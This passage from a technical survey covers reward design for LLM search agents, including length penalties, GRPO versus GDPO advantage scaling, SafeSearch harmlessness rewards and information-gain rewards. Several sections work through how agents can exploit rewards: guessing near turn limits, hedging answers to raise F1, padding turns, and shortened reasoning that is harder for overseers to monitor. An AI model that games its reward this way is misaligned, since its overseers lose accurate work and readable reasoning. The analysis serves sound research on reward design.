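| Fixed penalty of 1 | −1 | +1.58 | 0 | −1.58 |

The last row follows *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), which gives its search agent a reward of −1 if it reaches the turn limit without submitting an answer. This penalty strongly encourages the agent to submit one in time. But the wrong answers in this group now have an advantage of 0, so the update no longer discourages them, and an agent near its limit is better off guessing.

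Filtering has the opposite weakness. In the second row, a wrong answer lowers the probability of the agent's text while running out of tokens has no effect, so running out is the safer choice. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports that when filtering removed cut-off attempts from all PPO updates, the reward among finished attempts rose, but the share of attempts cut off approached 100 per cent and the overall reward stayed low. This happened because this kind of filtering optimises the reward among finished attempts only. An agent that finishes 10 of 100 attempts at a question and gets 9 right scores 0.9 by that measure, while one that finishes all 100 and gets 50 right scores 0.5. *EasyPPO* proposes filtering only the updates to the policy. The second model, which predicts the reward still to come, then keeps learning from the cut-off attempts, so finishing still counts as better than running out.

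*VL Norm* (2025) tested DAPO's two remedies, filtering and soft punishment, with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and neither helped. Filtering produced the longest responses, while soft punishment produced the shortest, which limited how much the model explored.

How to treat attempts that reach the length limit depends largely on why they reach it. DAPO's argument assumes that many of them contain sound reasoning, which is plausible in mathematics. *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, describes a 27-billion-parameter agent that searches the live web for up to 100 turns. The team found that many of its overlong attempts came from repetitive searches that turned up little, so they penalised redundant tool use instead of filtering out every overlong attempt. *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents that handle images as well as text, similarly penalises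 looping and reaching the cap, but only in failed attempts. Successful attempts are not penalised for their length, although repeated searches still lower their reward.

*LexiHorizon* intervenes during the attempt. When the agent has written too much without answering, the program discards the current search path and lets it start the question again. The update excludes the discarded text, so training never discourages the agent from looping.

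A length penalty for a search agent should count only the tokens that the agent wrote. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, each search can add 500 tokens of passages, so penalizing the length of the whole sequence would also penalize searching.

The way a program averages the update can favour certain lengths even without a length penalty. Long-MDR first averages over the tokens within each trajectory, so each token in a wrong 200-token trajectory is penalised ten times as strongly as each token in a wrong 2,000-token one. SearchArt uses DAPO's rule, which gives every token in the group the same weight, so longer trajectories contribute more to the update, whether they are rewarded or penalised.

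### Training without the instruction to reason

The usual Search-R1 prompt tells the model to reason every time it gets new information. To find out whether this helps, Xu and colleagues first compared reasoning length with accuracy for a trained 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent. Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. It also fell as the amount of retrieved text grew.

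This does not show that long reasoning causes errors. A hard question leads to more searches, more reasoning and more wrong answers, so length and failure would go together even if reasoning always helped. The following invented figures show how:

| Questions | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 90 right (80%) | 9 of 10 right (90%) |
| Hard | 2 of 10 right (20%) | 27 of 90 right (30%) |
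| All | 74 of 100 right | 36 of 100 right |

Long reasoning does better than short reasoning on both easy and hard questions, but it looks far worse overall because the agent uses it mostly on hard questions. Analyzing single-hop and multi-hop sets separately removes only part of this problem, since difficulty also varies within each set. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may have influenced the pattern.

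Their second experiment is more informative. They trained new agents with the Fast Thinking template, a prompt that replaces the instruction to reason with one to use the search results directly. They call the usual prompt the Slow Thinking template. Training used PPO, the exact-match reward and the same questions for both templates, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference between the resulting agents.

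| Test set | 7B, slow | 7B, fast | 3B, slow | 3B, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.451 | 0.463 | 0.396 | 0.390 |
| TriviaQA | 0.620 | 0.640 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| PopQA | 0.434 | 0.458 | 0.381 | 0.393 |
| HotpotQA | 0.361 | 0.427 | 0.263 | 0.282 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.386 | 0.360 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| MuSiQue | 0.163 | 0.156 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Bamboogle | 0.406 | 0.453 | 0.109 | 0.125 |
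| Average | 0.403 | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.297 |

Without the reasoning instruction, the average score rose at both model sizes, but HotpotQA accounts for almost half of the gain at 7 billion parameters. The larger agent did slightly worse without the instruction on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The original Search-R1 paper also reported higher averages with its reasoning prompt, 0.431 and 0.303, than the fast agents reached here. The results of two groups using much the same method therefore differed more than the results of the two templates. The experiment is good evidence that these agents answer about as well without the instruction, but weak evidence that reasoning makes their answers worse.

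The templates differed more clearly in stability. Training with the slow template tended to collapse at both model sizes, with a sudden surge in reasoning tags. Shortly before the 7-billion-parameter run collapsed, the number of tags in an attempt correlated with its reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in stable training. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO credited the tags for successes they had not caused, so the agent kept adding more.

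That explanation is plausible, but a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in reward. Xu and colleagues also give the measured period as 10 steps in the main text but 100 in the appendix. Over 100 steps, tags and rewards might both rise during training and so correlate even if extra tags never helped an attempt.

The printed trajectories show how the reasoning decayed. Before the collapse, an agent looking up the last time the Jacksonville Jaguars made the playoffs wrote "Jacksonville Jaguars", "last playoff appearance" and "2007" in separate pairs of reasoning tags. It then searched, added an empty pair and correctly answered "2017". After the collapse, in the *Curious George* attempt described earlier, the agent found the date in a passage but then repeatedly wrote "1941" between reasoning tags, even after a reminder of the correct format. This uncontrolled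 reasoning left the attempt without an answer, a failure that also appeared in the F1 training.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the reasoning does. *ToolSearcher* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search for software tools rather than facts. Adding a reasoning step before each search raised one score, Match, from 0.316 to 0.331 but lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.496. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where thinking did harm. In one, the model had a strong prior belief and turned a neutral query into a search for confirmation. In another, the model concluded that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching.

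*BranPO* (2026) gives an example in which a longer attempt helped. A 7-billion-parameter search agent reached a wrong intermediate conclusion, recognised that it was uncertain, refined its search terms and found the right answer. A rule that always favoured the shortest attempt would discourage that behaviour.

### Three rewards for length

Developers who want to control length have to decide which lengths to reward. Dao, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Lucy*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter web-search agent with a preferred reasoning length. If x is the number of reasoning tokens, the reward is the height of a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that leans to one side:

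$$r_{\mathrm{think}}(x) = \mathrm{SN}(x;\ \mu = 35,\ \sigma = 150,\ \alpha = -5)$$

Dao and colleagues describe the curve as centred at 35 tokens and say that it encourages succinct but informative reasoning. However, the skew of −5 moves the peak to about −20 tokens. Since length can't be negative, the reward is highest for no reasoning at all, at 0.0045, and falls to 0.0027 at 35 tokens and 0.00007 at 100. These values are very small, and the length term has a weight of only 0.1, compared with 3 for a term that rewards reading more pages per search. The length term would therefore hardly affect training unless the code rescales its values.

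Lucy learned to skip some reasoning. In one five-step task, it reasoned before writing queries but stopped reasoning when it read pages, which Dao and colleagues say made it 17.8 times faster. A length reward that is highest at zero would encourage this, although another part of the reward favoured using the reasoning tags. Lucy answered 78.3 per cent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly. A 4-billion-parameter agent from the same laboratory, trained to answer without explicit reasoning, scored 80.7 per cent. The two models differ in size, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of the length reward.

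A relative bonus avoids having to choose a preferred length. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, developed one for general reasoning models that solve mathematics problems without searching. Only right answers earn it. If ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest right answers to a question, a right answer of length ℓ earns

$$r_{\ell} = 1.14\,\frac{\ell_{\max}-\ell}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}} + 0.05$$

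The shortest right answer therefore earns 1.19 and the longest 0.05. Length is compared only between attempts at the same question, so a hard problem can take more tokens than an easy one without lowering the reward.

Models rarely produce short attempts on their own, so Han and colleagues take three full attempts at each problem, cut off the reasoning in each after 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and prompt the model to answer immediately from each point. In a preliminary test with a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the first 75 per cent of the reasoning preserved over 90 per cent of the right answers. Keeping the first 50 per cent preserved only about 75 per cent of them, so the later reasoning was often, but not always, redundant.

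A relative bonus can also discourage a right answer. The full reward also includes 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for a well-formed one. Suppose three right answers take 1,000 tokens each, a fourth takes 3,000, and a fifth answer is well-formed but wrong. The rewards are 2.19 for each short right answer, 1.05 for the long one and 0.10 for the wrong one, and the advantages are +0.76, −0.58 and −1.71. If the agent spent the extra 2,000 tokens on a check that happened to find no error, the update discourages checking, which might correct the answer to another question.

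Han and colleagues compared several versions of the bonus on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Length bonus | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Right answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |
| Right answers only, with more weight on accuracy | 62.4% | 4,547 |

Surprisingly, giving the brevity bonus to wrong answers as well made responses longer. Han and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals from short wrong answers and long right ones. But responses were almost as long in the last row, where only right answers got the bonus and the weight on accuracy was raised from 0.9 to 1.5, so the method is evidently sensitive to its weights. The principle that a quick failure should earn no reward is therefore a stronger reason to exclude wrong answers than this single comparison.

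SearchArt rewards a wide range of lengths equally. Its reward counts turns, each of which can contain reasoning and a tool call, and with a limit of 100 turns it amounts to

$$R_{\mathrm{turn}} = \begin{cases} -1 + (N/10)^2 & N < 10 \\ (N-10)/10 & 10 \le N < 20 \\ 1 & 20 \le N \le 70 \\ (80-N)/10 & 70 < N \le 80 \\ -\left((N-80)/20\right)^2 & N > 80 \end{cases}$$

The next table compares the three length terms before weighting.

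| Reward | Short | Middle | Long | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 0.0045 at 0 tokens | 0.0027 at 35 tokens | 0.00007 at 100 tokens | The whole reward is 0 |
| Han and colleagues | 1.19 for the shortest right answer | 0.62 halfway between | 0.05 for the longest | No length bonus |
| SearchArt | −0.75 at 5 turns | 1 from 20 to 70 turns | −0.25 at 90 turns, −1 at 100 | The same as for a right answer |

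SearchArt's turn reward penalises stopping early, which suits its training questions because they come with search records of 20 to 149 turns. On an easy question, it would reward an agent for taking fifteen unnecessary turns after finding the answer in five. It also rewards wrong answers that take the favoured number of turns. If the turn reward has a weight above 0.57, a wrong answer after 30 turns gets a higher total reward than a right one after 5. Because the turn reward counts only turns, it isn't affected by how long an agent reasons within each one.

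Training on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning raised the SearchArt agent's accuracy on BrowseComp from 61.00 to 70.06 per cent. The median attempt still took 20 turns, but the mean rose from 34.1 to 37.6. The longest tenth of attempts took about 99 turns or more, compared with 81 before training, so the penalty for looping did not keep them within the favoured range. The team did not test the turn reward separately, so its share of the accuracy gain is unknown.

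### When short reasoning leaves less to inspect

Short reasoning is most clearly efficient when the search record already shows where the answer came from. In one of Xu and colleagues' fast-template trajectories, the agent searched for the date Nigeria's capital moved from Lagos to Abuja, received a passage giving 12 December 1991, and answered with that date. A reviewer can check this in seconds without any written reasoning, because the program records the queries and passages whatever the agent writes. When a model solves a mathematics problem without tools, however, the reviewer has only its written reasoning to check.

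The search record does not show which passages the agent relied on or why it stopped. BranPO describes an agent that accepted an out-of-date result and another that retrieved all the evidence it needed and then contradicted it. A reviewer could find both errors by checking the passages, but after dozens of turns there would be a lot to read. Lucy stopped reasoning during the reading steps, where a note about the evidence would be most useful.

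Training a model to reason more briefly does not always make its reasoning misleading or harm monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports this after comparing three methods on general reasoning models: a fixed cap on length during training, a target length in the prompt, and a bonus for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

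That result may not carry over to search agents, whose reasoning is often much shorter to begin with. Han and colleagues' model still wrote 2,710 tokens per problem after training, which is plenty for a reviewer to read, but a search agent that goes from 35 tokens to none leaves no reasoning to review.

More text is not always more informative either, as the agent that kept repeating "1941" showed. Developers could penalise repetition while requiring the agent to write a short note after each search, identifying the useful passage and what it took from it. In the SE-Search experiment described earlier, such notes raised accuracy slightly.

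## Combining several aims in one reward

The reward has to combine correctness with penalties for searching and for long reasoning. How a developer combines them determines which trade-offs increase the agent's reward, such as giving up a little accuracy for much shorter reasoning.

### Four ways to join two aims

Let R be the answer score and S a score from 0 to 1 for a secondary aim, such as using few searches. The table shows the reward for three attempts under each method. Methods that weight S use a weight of 0.2.

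| Method | Reward | Right answer, S = 0.2 | Half-right answer, S = 1 | Wrong answer, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | R + 0.2S | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Product | R × S | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gate | R + 0.2S if R = 1, otherwise R | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Separate stages | R first, S later | 1, then 0.20 | 0.50, then 1 | 0, then 1 |

A weighted sum lets the agent make up for a wrong answer with a good secondary score. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, using length penalties on mathematics and chat tasks. Adding a penalty to the task reward lowered task performance at every weight they tried, while multiplying the task reward by a length factor did not.

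Multiplying the correctness score by an efficiency factor gives a wrong answer no reward, however brief it is. With partial credit, however, an agent can sometimes earn more by searching less and giving a worse answer. Suppose the reward is F1 × 0.9^N for N searches. An agent that hedges with "1939 1941" after one search earns 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.60, slightly more than the 0.59 for a fully correct answer after five. With exact match, another search is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than a ninth of its current value. An agent with a 10 per cent chance needs to gain only about 1 percentage point, while one with an 80 per cent chance needs about 9, so multiplying discourages searching on hard questions less than a fixed penalty per search does.

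With a gate, as in SAAS and LexiHorizon, the secondary term counts only when the answer is right. A lucky guess without a search can still score higher than a right answer that the agent checked. If the gate uses F1, the developer also has to choose the score at which it opens. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) opens it at any F1 above 0, so "Luther Burbank" would qualify for the secondary rewards when the correct answer is Luther Gulick.

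R1-Searcher trains the agent in separate stages, first to make search calls and then to answer. Separate stages prevent the agent from trading one aim for another within an attempt, but the second stage can undo the first because its reward may not protect what the agent learned earlier. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training models for safety after usefulness made them safer but less capable, a loss known as the safety tax.

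### How GRPO magnifies a small charge

Suppose four attempts at a question are all right, after 1, 2, 3 and 4 searches, and each search costs c. The mean reward is 1 − 2.5c, so the attempts differ from it by 1.5c, 0.5c, −0.5c and −1.5c. Their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1.5c)^2 + (0.5c)^2 + (0.5c)^2 + (1.5c)^2}{4}} = 1.118c$$

Dividing by it cancels c. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether a search costs 0.01 or 0.2. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 3 instead of 4, get 1.16 and 0.39.)

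The next table applies a charge of 0.01 to other groups with the same search counts.

| Group | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | 4 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Only the middle two right | −0.97 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −1.03 |
| All wrong, ungated charge | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All wrong, gated charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed group, the advantages would be +1 and −1 without the penalty, and the penalty changes them by at most 0.03. The all-wrong groups have the problem with flat penalties described earlier, and the gate removes it.

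*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with 1-or-0 rewards, the update from a group of attempts scales with the standard deviation of their rewards, so it is largest when half the attempts are correct. When all the attempts are correct, the penalty for searches or reasoning length alone determines the update. LexiHorizon's search bonus had the same effect. Standardising the rewards then gives differences in the penalty as much weight as the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer.

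This can teach the agent to skip useful searches, even with a gate. Suppose a second search raises the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 90 per cent, and each group contains two attempts with one search and two with two. A charge of 0.01 is small compared with the 10-point gain in accuracy, so it should not deter the second search. But all four attempts will be correct in 52 per cent of groups, and in those groups the one-search attempts get an advantage of +1 and the two-search attempts get −1. Averaged over all groups, this contributes 1.04 in advantage against the second search, while groups with both correct and incorrect answers contribute only 0.22 in its favour, so the net update discourages it. This may partly explain why SAAS lost accuracy on multi-hop questions.

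The problem grows as the agent improves. If each of four attempts has a 50 per cent chance of success, all four succeed in 6 per cent of groups. That share rises to 41 per cent when the chance of success is 80 per cent, and to 81 per cent when it is 95 per cent.

The length experiments fit this arithmetic. Ordinary GRPO training scored 87.2 on the mathematics set MATH500, using 5,788 tokens per answer. When Li, Lou and colleagues tested a gated length penalty with a weight of 0.01, the score fell to 76.0 and the length to 1,349 tokens. A weight of 0.2 gave almost the same length, 1,265 tokens, but a lower score of 60.5. Neither weight reduced the score on the much harder AIME24 problems, where groups in which every answer is correct should be rarer.

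However, magnification does not always do such damage. The product also gives full-sized advantages to attempts in a group where every answer is right, yet Li, Lou and colleagues' version scored 88.7 on MATH500 with 2,405 tokens. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation, reports similarly mixed results. Its reward was the share of up to 40 people who had named the recommended item, and standardising within a group could give an item named by one person the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally.

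Yang and colleagues fixed abstention rewards by skipping the division by the standard deviation, and the same change works here. In the example of the second search, the reward for correctness then favours searching again by 0.10 on average, and the search penalty counts against it by only 0.01, as the developer intended.

### Standardising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a different fix. Their method standardises each reward within the group, takes a weighted sum of the results, and then standardises the sums across the whole training batch.

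GDPO is designed to address a related loss of information. Suppose two attempts are scored on two rewards, each worth 1 or 0, and the first attempt earns neither. GRPO gives the second attempt an advantage of +1 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it +1 for one reward and +2 for both, before it normalizes advantages across the batch.

GDPO also removes the magnification, but only if the developer applies the weight after standardising the search reward. If the weight is instead a penalty of 0.01 inside that reward, standardising cancels it. The next table shows both cases before the batch step.

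| Group | Weight after standardising | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | 4 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All right | 0.01 | +0.013 | +0.004 | −0.004 | −0.013 |
| Only the middle two right | 1 | +0.34 | +1.45 | +0.55 | −2.34 |
| Only the middle two right | 0.01 | −0.99 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.01 |

With equal weights, GDPO extends the problem to groups that mix correct and wrong answers, where the wrong answer after one search now gets a positive advantage. Giving the search penalty a small weight fixes this as long as the batch contains enough mixed groups. If nearly every group contains only correct answers, the batch's standard deviation is also tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the penalty again.

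Penalizing searches only when the answer is right creates another problem, because wrong answers then get the best possible search score, which is 0. In the mixed group above, equal weights would give the right answer that used three searches an advantage of −0.35 and each wrong answer −0.04. Developers can avoid this by giving right answers a bonus for using fewer searches instead, but this raises every right answer's score relative to the wrong ones, even if it used many searches. *Act Wisely* (2026), a method for agents that also handle images, therefore compares tool use only among right answers, and only if the group has at least two. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the separation to PPO, using a second model to predict correctness and tool efficiency separately.

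GDPO has usually done better than GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. GRPO without the division scored 29.3 per cent and never produced the right format. The format reward may have been too weak without rescaling, because it ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

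Their mathematics experiments also compare a sum with a gate. The secondary reward was 1 if a response stayed within 4,000 tokens, and the gated version also required a right answer. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Sum, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
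| Gate, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gate, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both ungated versions scored below the untrained model. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. The gate preserved accuracy better than a smaller weight did, but only the gated version with GDPO scored above the untrained model.

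For search agents, the best evidence comes from MultiSearch, a method by Liu, Mao and colleagues in which the agent sends several queries at once and then writes down the useful evidence. Its reward is F1, plus 0.1 if it averages more than two queries per step and 0.1 if its notes contain the reference answer. On the usual seven test sets, GDPO raised average exact match from 0.403 to 0.445 for the 7-billion-parameter base model and from 0.384 to 0.416 for the 3-billion-parameter instruct model. Under GRPO, the agent quickly learned to send more queries, which was the easiest reward to earn, but its answers improved more slowly.

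The 3-billion instruct model scored 0.397 without the two secondary rewards and 0.384 with them under GRPO. The rewards therefore seem to have hurt under GRPO and helped under GDPO. But they are bonuses for behaviour meant to improve answers, so increasing their influence is less risky than increasing the influence of a penalty on searches. The result is not evidence that GDPO makes such a penalty safe.

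### WebSeer: a product and a sum in one reward

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, trained a 14-billion-parameter agent that can submit several answers during training. After each submission, the program tells the agent its F1 score, and if the score is too low, the agent may continue searching. The reward for T submissions and an output of length L is

$$R = F_1\,\alpha^{T} - \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{L-L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\max}-L_{\text{safe}}}\right)\right)$$

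The discount α is at most 1. With α = 0.9, a correct first answer earns a reward of 0.90. An agent that submits "Luther H. Gulick" earns 0.72, but correcting it to "Luther Gulick" on a second attempt raises the reward to 0.81. The discount penalizes guessing only if the final answer gets some credit, since a final F1 of 0 earns 0 after any number of submissions.

The length penalty has the same form as DAPO's soft overlong punishment. It is added to the reward whether or not the answer is correct, so brevity can outweigh correctness, which the product reward prevents. For example, a correct first answer at the maximum length earns 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, less than a short wrong answer.

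Showing the agent its score during training also gives it information that it won't have in use. The tests allowed only one answer, so they measured whether what the agent learned in training carried over. It did to some extent, because when He and colleagues allowed only one submission during training, accuracy fell from 70.9 to 67.3 per cent on HotpotQA and from 78.9 to 76.0 per cent on SimpleQA.

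The next table gives accuracy as judged by a language model. The untrained model used the same tools as WebSeer.

| Agent (14B) | Search | NQ | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Local Wikipedia | 66.9% | 69.8% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| WebSeer | Local Wikipedia | 81.9% | 70.9% | 76.0% | 35.0% |
| Untrained model | Web | 72.5% | 67.9% | 80.3% | 26.6% |
| WebSeer | Web | 82.8% | 72.3% | 84.2% | 35.2% |

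WebSeer also scored 90.0 per cent on SimpleQA using web search, while Search-R1 scored 36.4 per cent. Most of that gap comes from the tools, because the untrained model scored 85.7 per cent with web search.

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on worked examples that included rejected answers and further attempts. This raised its average number of tool calls on HotpotQA from 3.6 to 13.4. After reinforcement learning, the average fell to 7.9 and accuracy rose slightly, although the reward has no penalty for tool calls. The length penalty may have caused the drop, but He and colleagues did not test it or the discount separately in their ablations. Their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little from reinforcement learning and often produced repetitive text or malformed tool calls.

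### SafeSearch: adding harmlessness

An agent trained only to find answers may also find them for people who intend harm. Zhan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The model gave harmful responses to 14.3 per cent of them without search, 27.3 per cent as a search agent, and 36.3 per cent after exact-match training.

Their method, SafeSearch, trains for both aims at once by mixing 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful requests. Ordinary questions use exact match with a small format penalty. For a harmful request, a language model judges the response and each query, and a well-formed attempt earns

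$$R_{\text{safety}} = 0.5\left(F + 0.01\sum_{t=1}^{N} 0.9^{\,t-1}v_t\right)$$

The response score F is −1.5 if the response is unsafe and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. For example, a response that refuses to explain how to track someone secretly but explains the law on tracking might earn a high score. Each query adds v, which is 1 if the query is safe and −3.5 if it is not, for up to three queries.

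Helpfulness counts only if the response is safe, but the agent can still gain by taking risks. A refusal with a helpfulness of 1 gives F = 1. An attempt with a helpfulness of 3 and a probability q of being unsafe has an expected value of 3 − 4.5q, which is higher than the refusal's as long as q is below about 44 per cent.

The next table shows what the reward terms contributed in the 7-billion-parameter agent. The first three columns of figures are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and the last is an average over TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Bamboogle.

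| Training | Harmful responses | Helpfulness of safe responses | Requests with a search | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 52.0% | 2.56 | 68.0% | 44.0% |
| SafeSearch | 8.5% | 2.66 | 11.7% | 45.2% |
| Without the query term | 14.5% | 2.48 | 33.8% | 43.2% |
| Without the helpfulness score | 7.4% | 1.99 | 21.4% | 43.5% |
| Without either | 4.5% | 1.89 | 6.2% | 41.3% |

Rewarding safety alone produced the fewest harmful responses, but the agent rarely searched and gave the least helpful responses. The full reward produced more helpful but somewhat more harmful responses than safety alone, as expected from the arithmetic. Blocking the exact-match agent's unsafe queries or removing unsafe documents from its results made little difference.

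The reward term for queries improved both safety and helpfulness, even though an unsafe first query lowers the reward by only 0.0175. Zhan and colleagues used PPO and placed this reward at the end of the query, so it was credited to the query that earned it. If GRPO were used with one total reward per attempt, the rewards for a group of equally safe and helpful responses would differ only in this term, and standardisation would magnify that difference as it does with a search penalty.

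SafeSearch worked less well on the 3-billion-parameter model. It cut the rate of harmful responses to WildTeaming, a set of prompts written to get around safety training, from 88.6 to 48.9 per cent, compared with 87.3 to 15.6 per cent on the larger model. The judge used in training also scored the tests, which may make the results at both sizes look better than they should. The agents searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where instructions for causing harm are scarcer than on the open web.

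## Information gain as a measure of a useful search

AutoSearch mainly credits a search that improves the agent's provisional answer, so it can miss partial progress. In the perfume example, learning that the singer is Britney Spears brings the agent closer to her birthplace even if its provisional answer is still wrong. Information gain captures such progress by measuring how a search changes the agent's probabilities for all possible answers.

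### From a belief to an expected gain

A belief b gives each possible answer y a probability b(y). Its uncertainty is usually measured by Shannon entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_y b(y)\,\ln b(y)$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely (0.69 for two answers, 1.39 for four). Before searching, an agent might assign a probability of 50 per cent to Houston, 25 per cent to McComb and 25 per cent to Kentwood, the Louisiana town where Spears grew up, which gives an entropy of 1.04. If the first search rules out Houston and leaves McComb at 80 per cent and Kentwood at 20 per cent, entropy falls to 0.50, so the realised information gain is 0.54.

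The agent has to choose a query before it sees the results. The expected information gain of a search a is therefore an average over the results o that it might return, where b_o is the belief after reading o:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a \mid b) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(b_o)\big]$$

The idea goes back to Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which applies its measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) instead values information by how much it improves the expected payoff of a decision.

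Information gain can reward a search that has no decision value because it never changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and a further search would move that to either 90 or 70 per cent, with equal chance. Average entropy would fall from 0.50 to 0.47, so the search has a positive expected information gain. But the agent would give the same answer in both cases and still be right 80 per cent of the time, so the search has no decision value under exact match. It would have some if abstaining earned 0.75, because the agent could then abstain at 70 per cent, which would raise its expected reward from 0.80 to 0.825.

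### Three properties and their assumptions

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to search agents in a method called InfoReasoner. It describes three properties that make information gain attractive as a reward.

First, expected gain is never negative if the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and knows how likely each result is under each answer. Hu and colleagues make this an axiom for any measure of uncertainty. For entropy it can be proved, because expected gain then equals the mutual information between the answer and the search result, which is never negative. Language models don't update this consistently. To keep the theory tractable, Hu and colleagues assume that a model's reading of new evidence doesn't depend on what it already believed, and they acknowledge that confirmation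 bias breaks this assumption.

The gain from a particular search can be negative, even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure the answer is Houston, with McComb as the only alternative, and consults a source that is right 80 per cent of the time.

| The source names | Chance, as the agent sees it | New belief in Houston | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
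| Houston | 74% | 97% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| McComb | 26% | 69% | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The expected gain is +0.07, but if the source correctly names McComb, the realised gain is −0.29. Hu and colleagues regard negative gains as a useful penalty for retrieving misleading documents. But an entropy reward would also penalise this search, which had begun to correct a mistake. Entropy can rise temporarily during a successful search. *Align While Search* describes an agent that was looking for an object. Its entropy rose while it explored unlikely places, then dropped sharply once the evidence pointed to the cabinets.

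The second property is additivity. If the belief after search t is b_t, the gains from T searches add up to the total fall in uncertainty:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big] = H(b_0)-H(b_T)$$

This is called telescoping, because each intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It holds for any sequence of beliefs, even irrational ones, as long as each gain is measured from the belief held after the previous search. Hu and colleagues give an example in which one document identifies Buzzcocks as the band behind the album *Love Bites* and another says that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. The gains from each document, measured separately, added up to less than the gain from reading both. This is consistent with additivity, because the second document gives more information to an agent that already knows the band's name.

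The third property is that a more informative source never has a lower expected gain. In the strict sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, source A is at least as informative as source B if one could reproduce B's results by discarding or scrambling parts of A's. For example, the top three passages for a query are at least as informative as the top one, because one can discard the other two. The property doesn't rank a medical database against a sports archive, since neither can reproduce the other's results. It also assumes that extra text doesn't distract the reader, which may not be true of a small language model.

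### How entropy rewards confident errors

A reward can use the correct answer's probability instead of the entropy of the whole belief. If p_t is the probability of the correct answer after search t, the gain is ln p_t − ln p_{t−1}. Suppose this probability starts at 0.1 and the agent makes three searches, with the second repeating the first.

| Search | Probability before | Probability after | Gain |
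|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 |
| Repeated | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New query | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

The repeated search has zero information gain, so it receives no reward, whereas an exact-match reward under GRPO would give all three searches the same credit. However, the agent loses no reward by repeating a search unless another part of the reward penalizes repetition.

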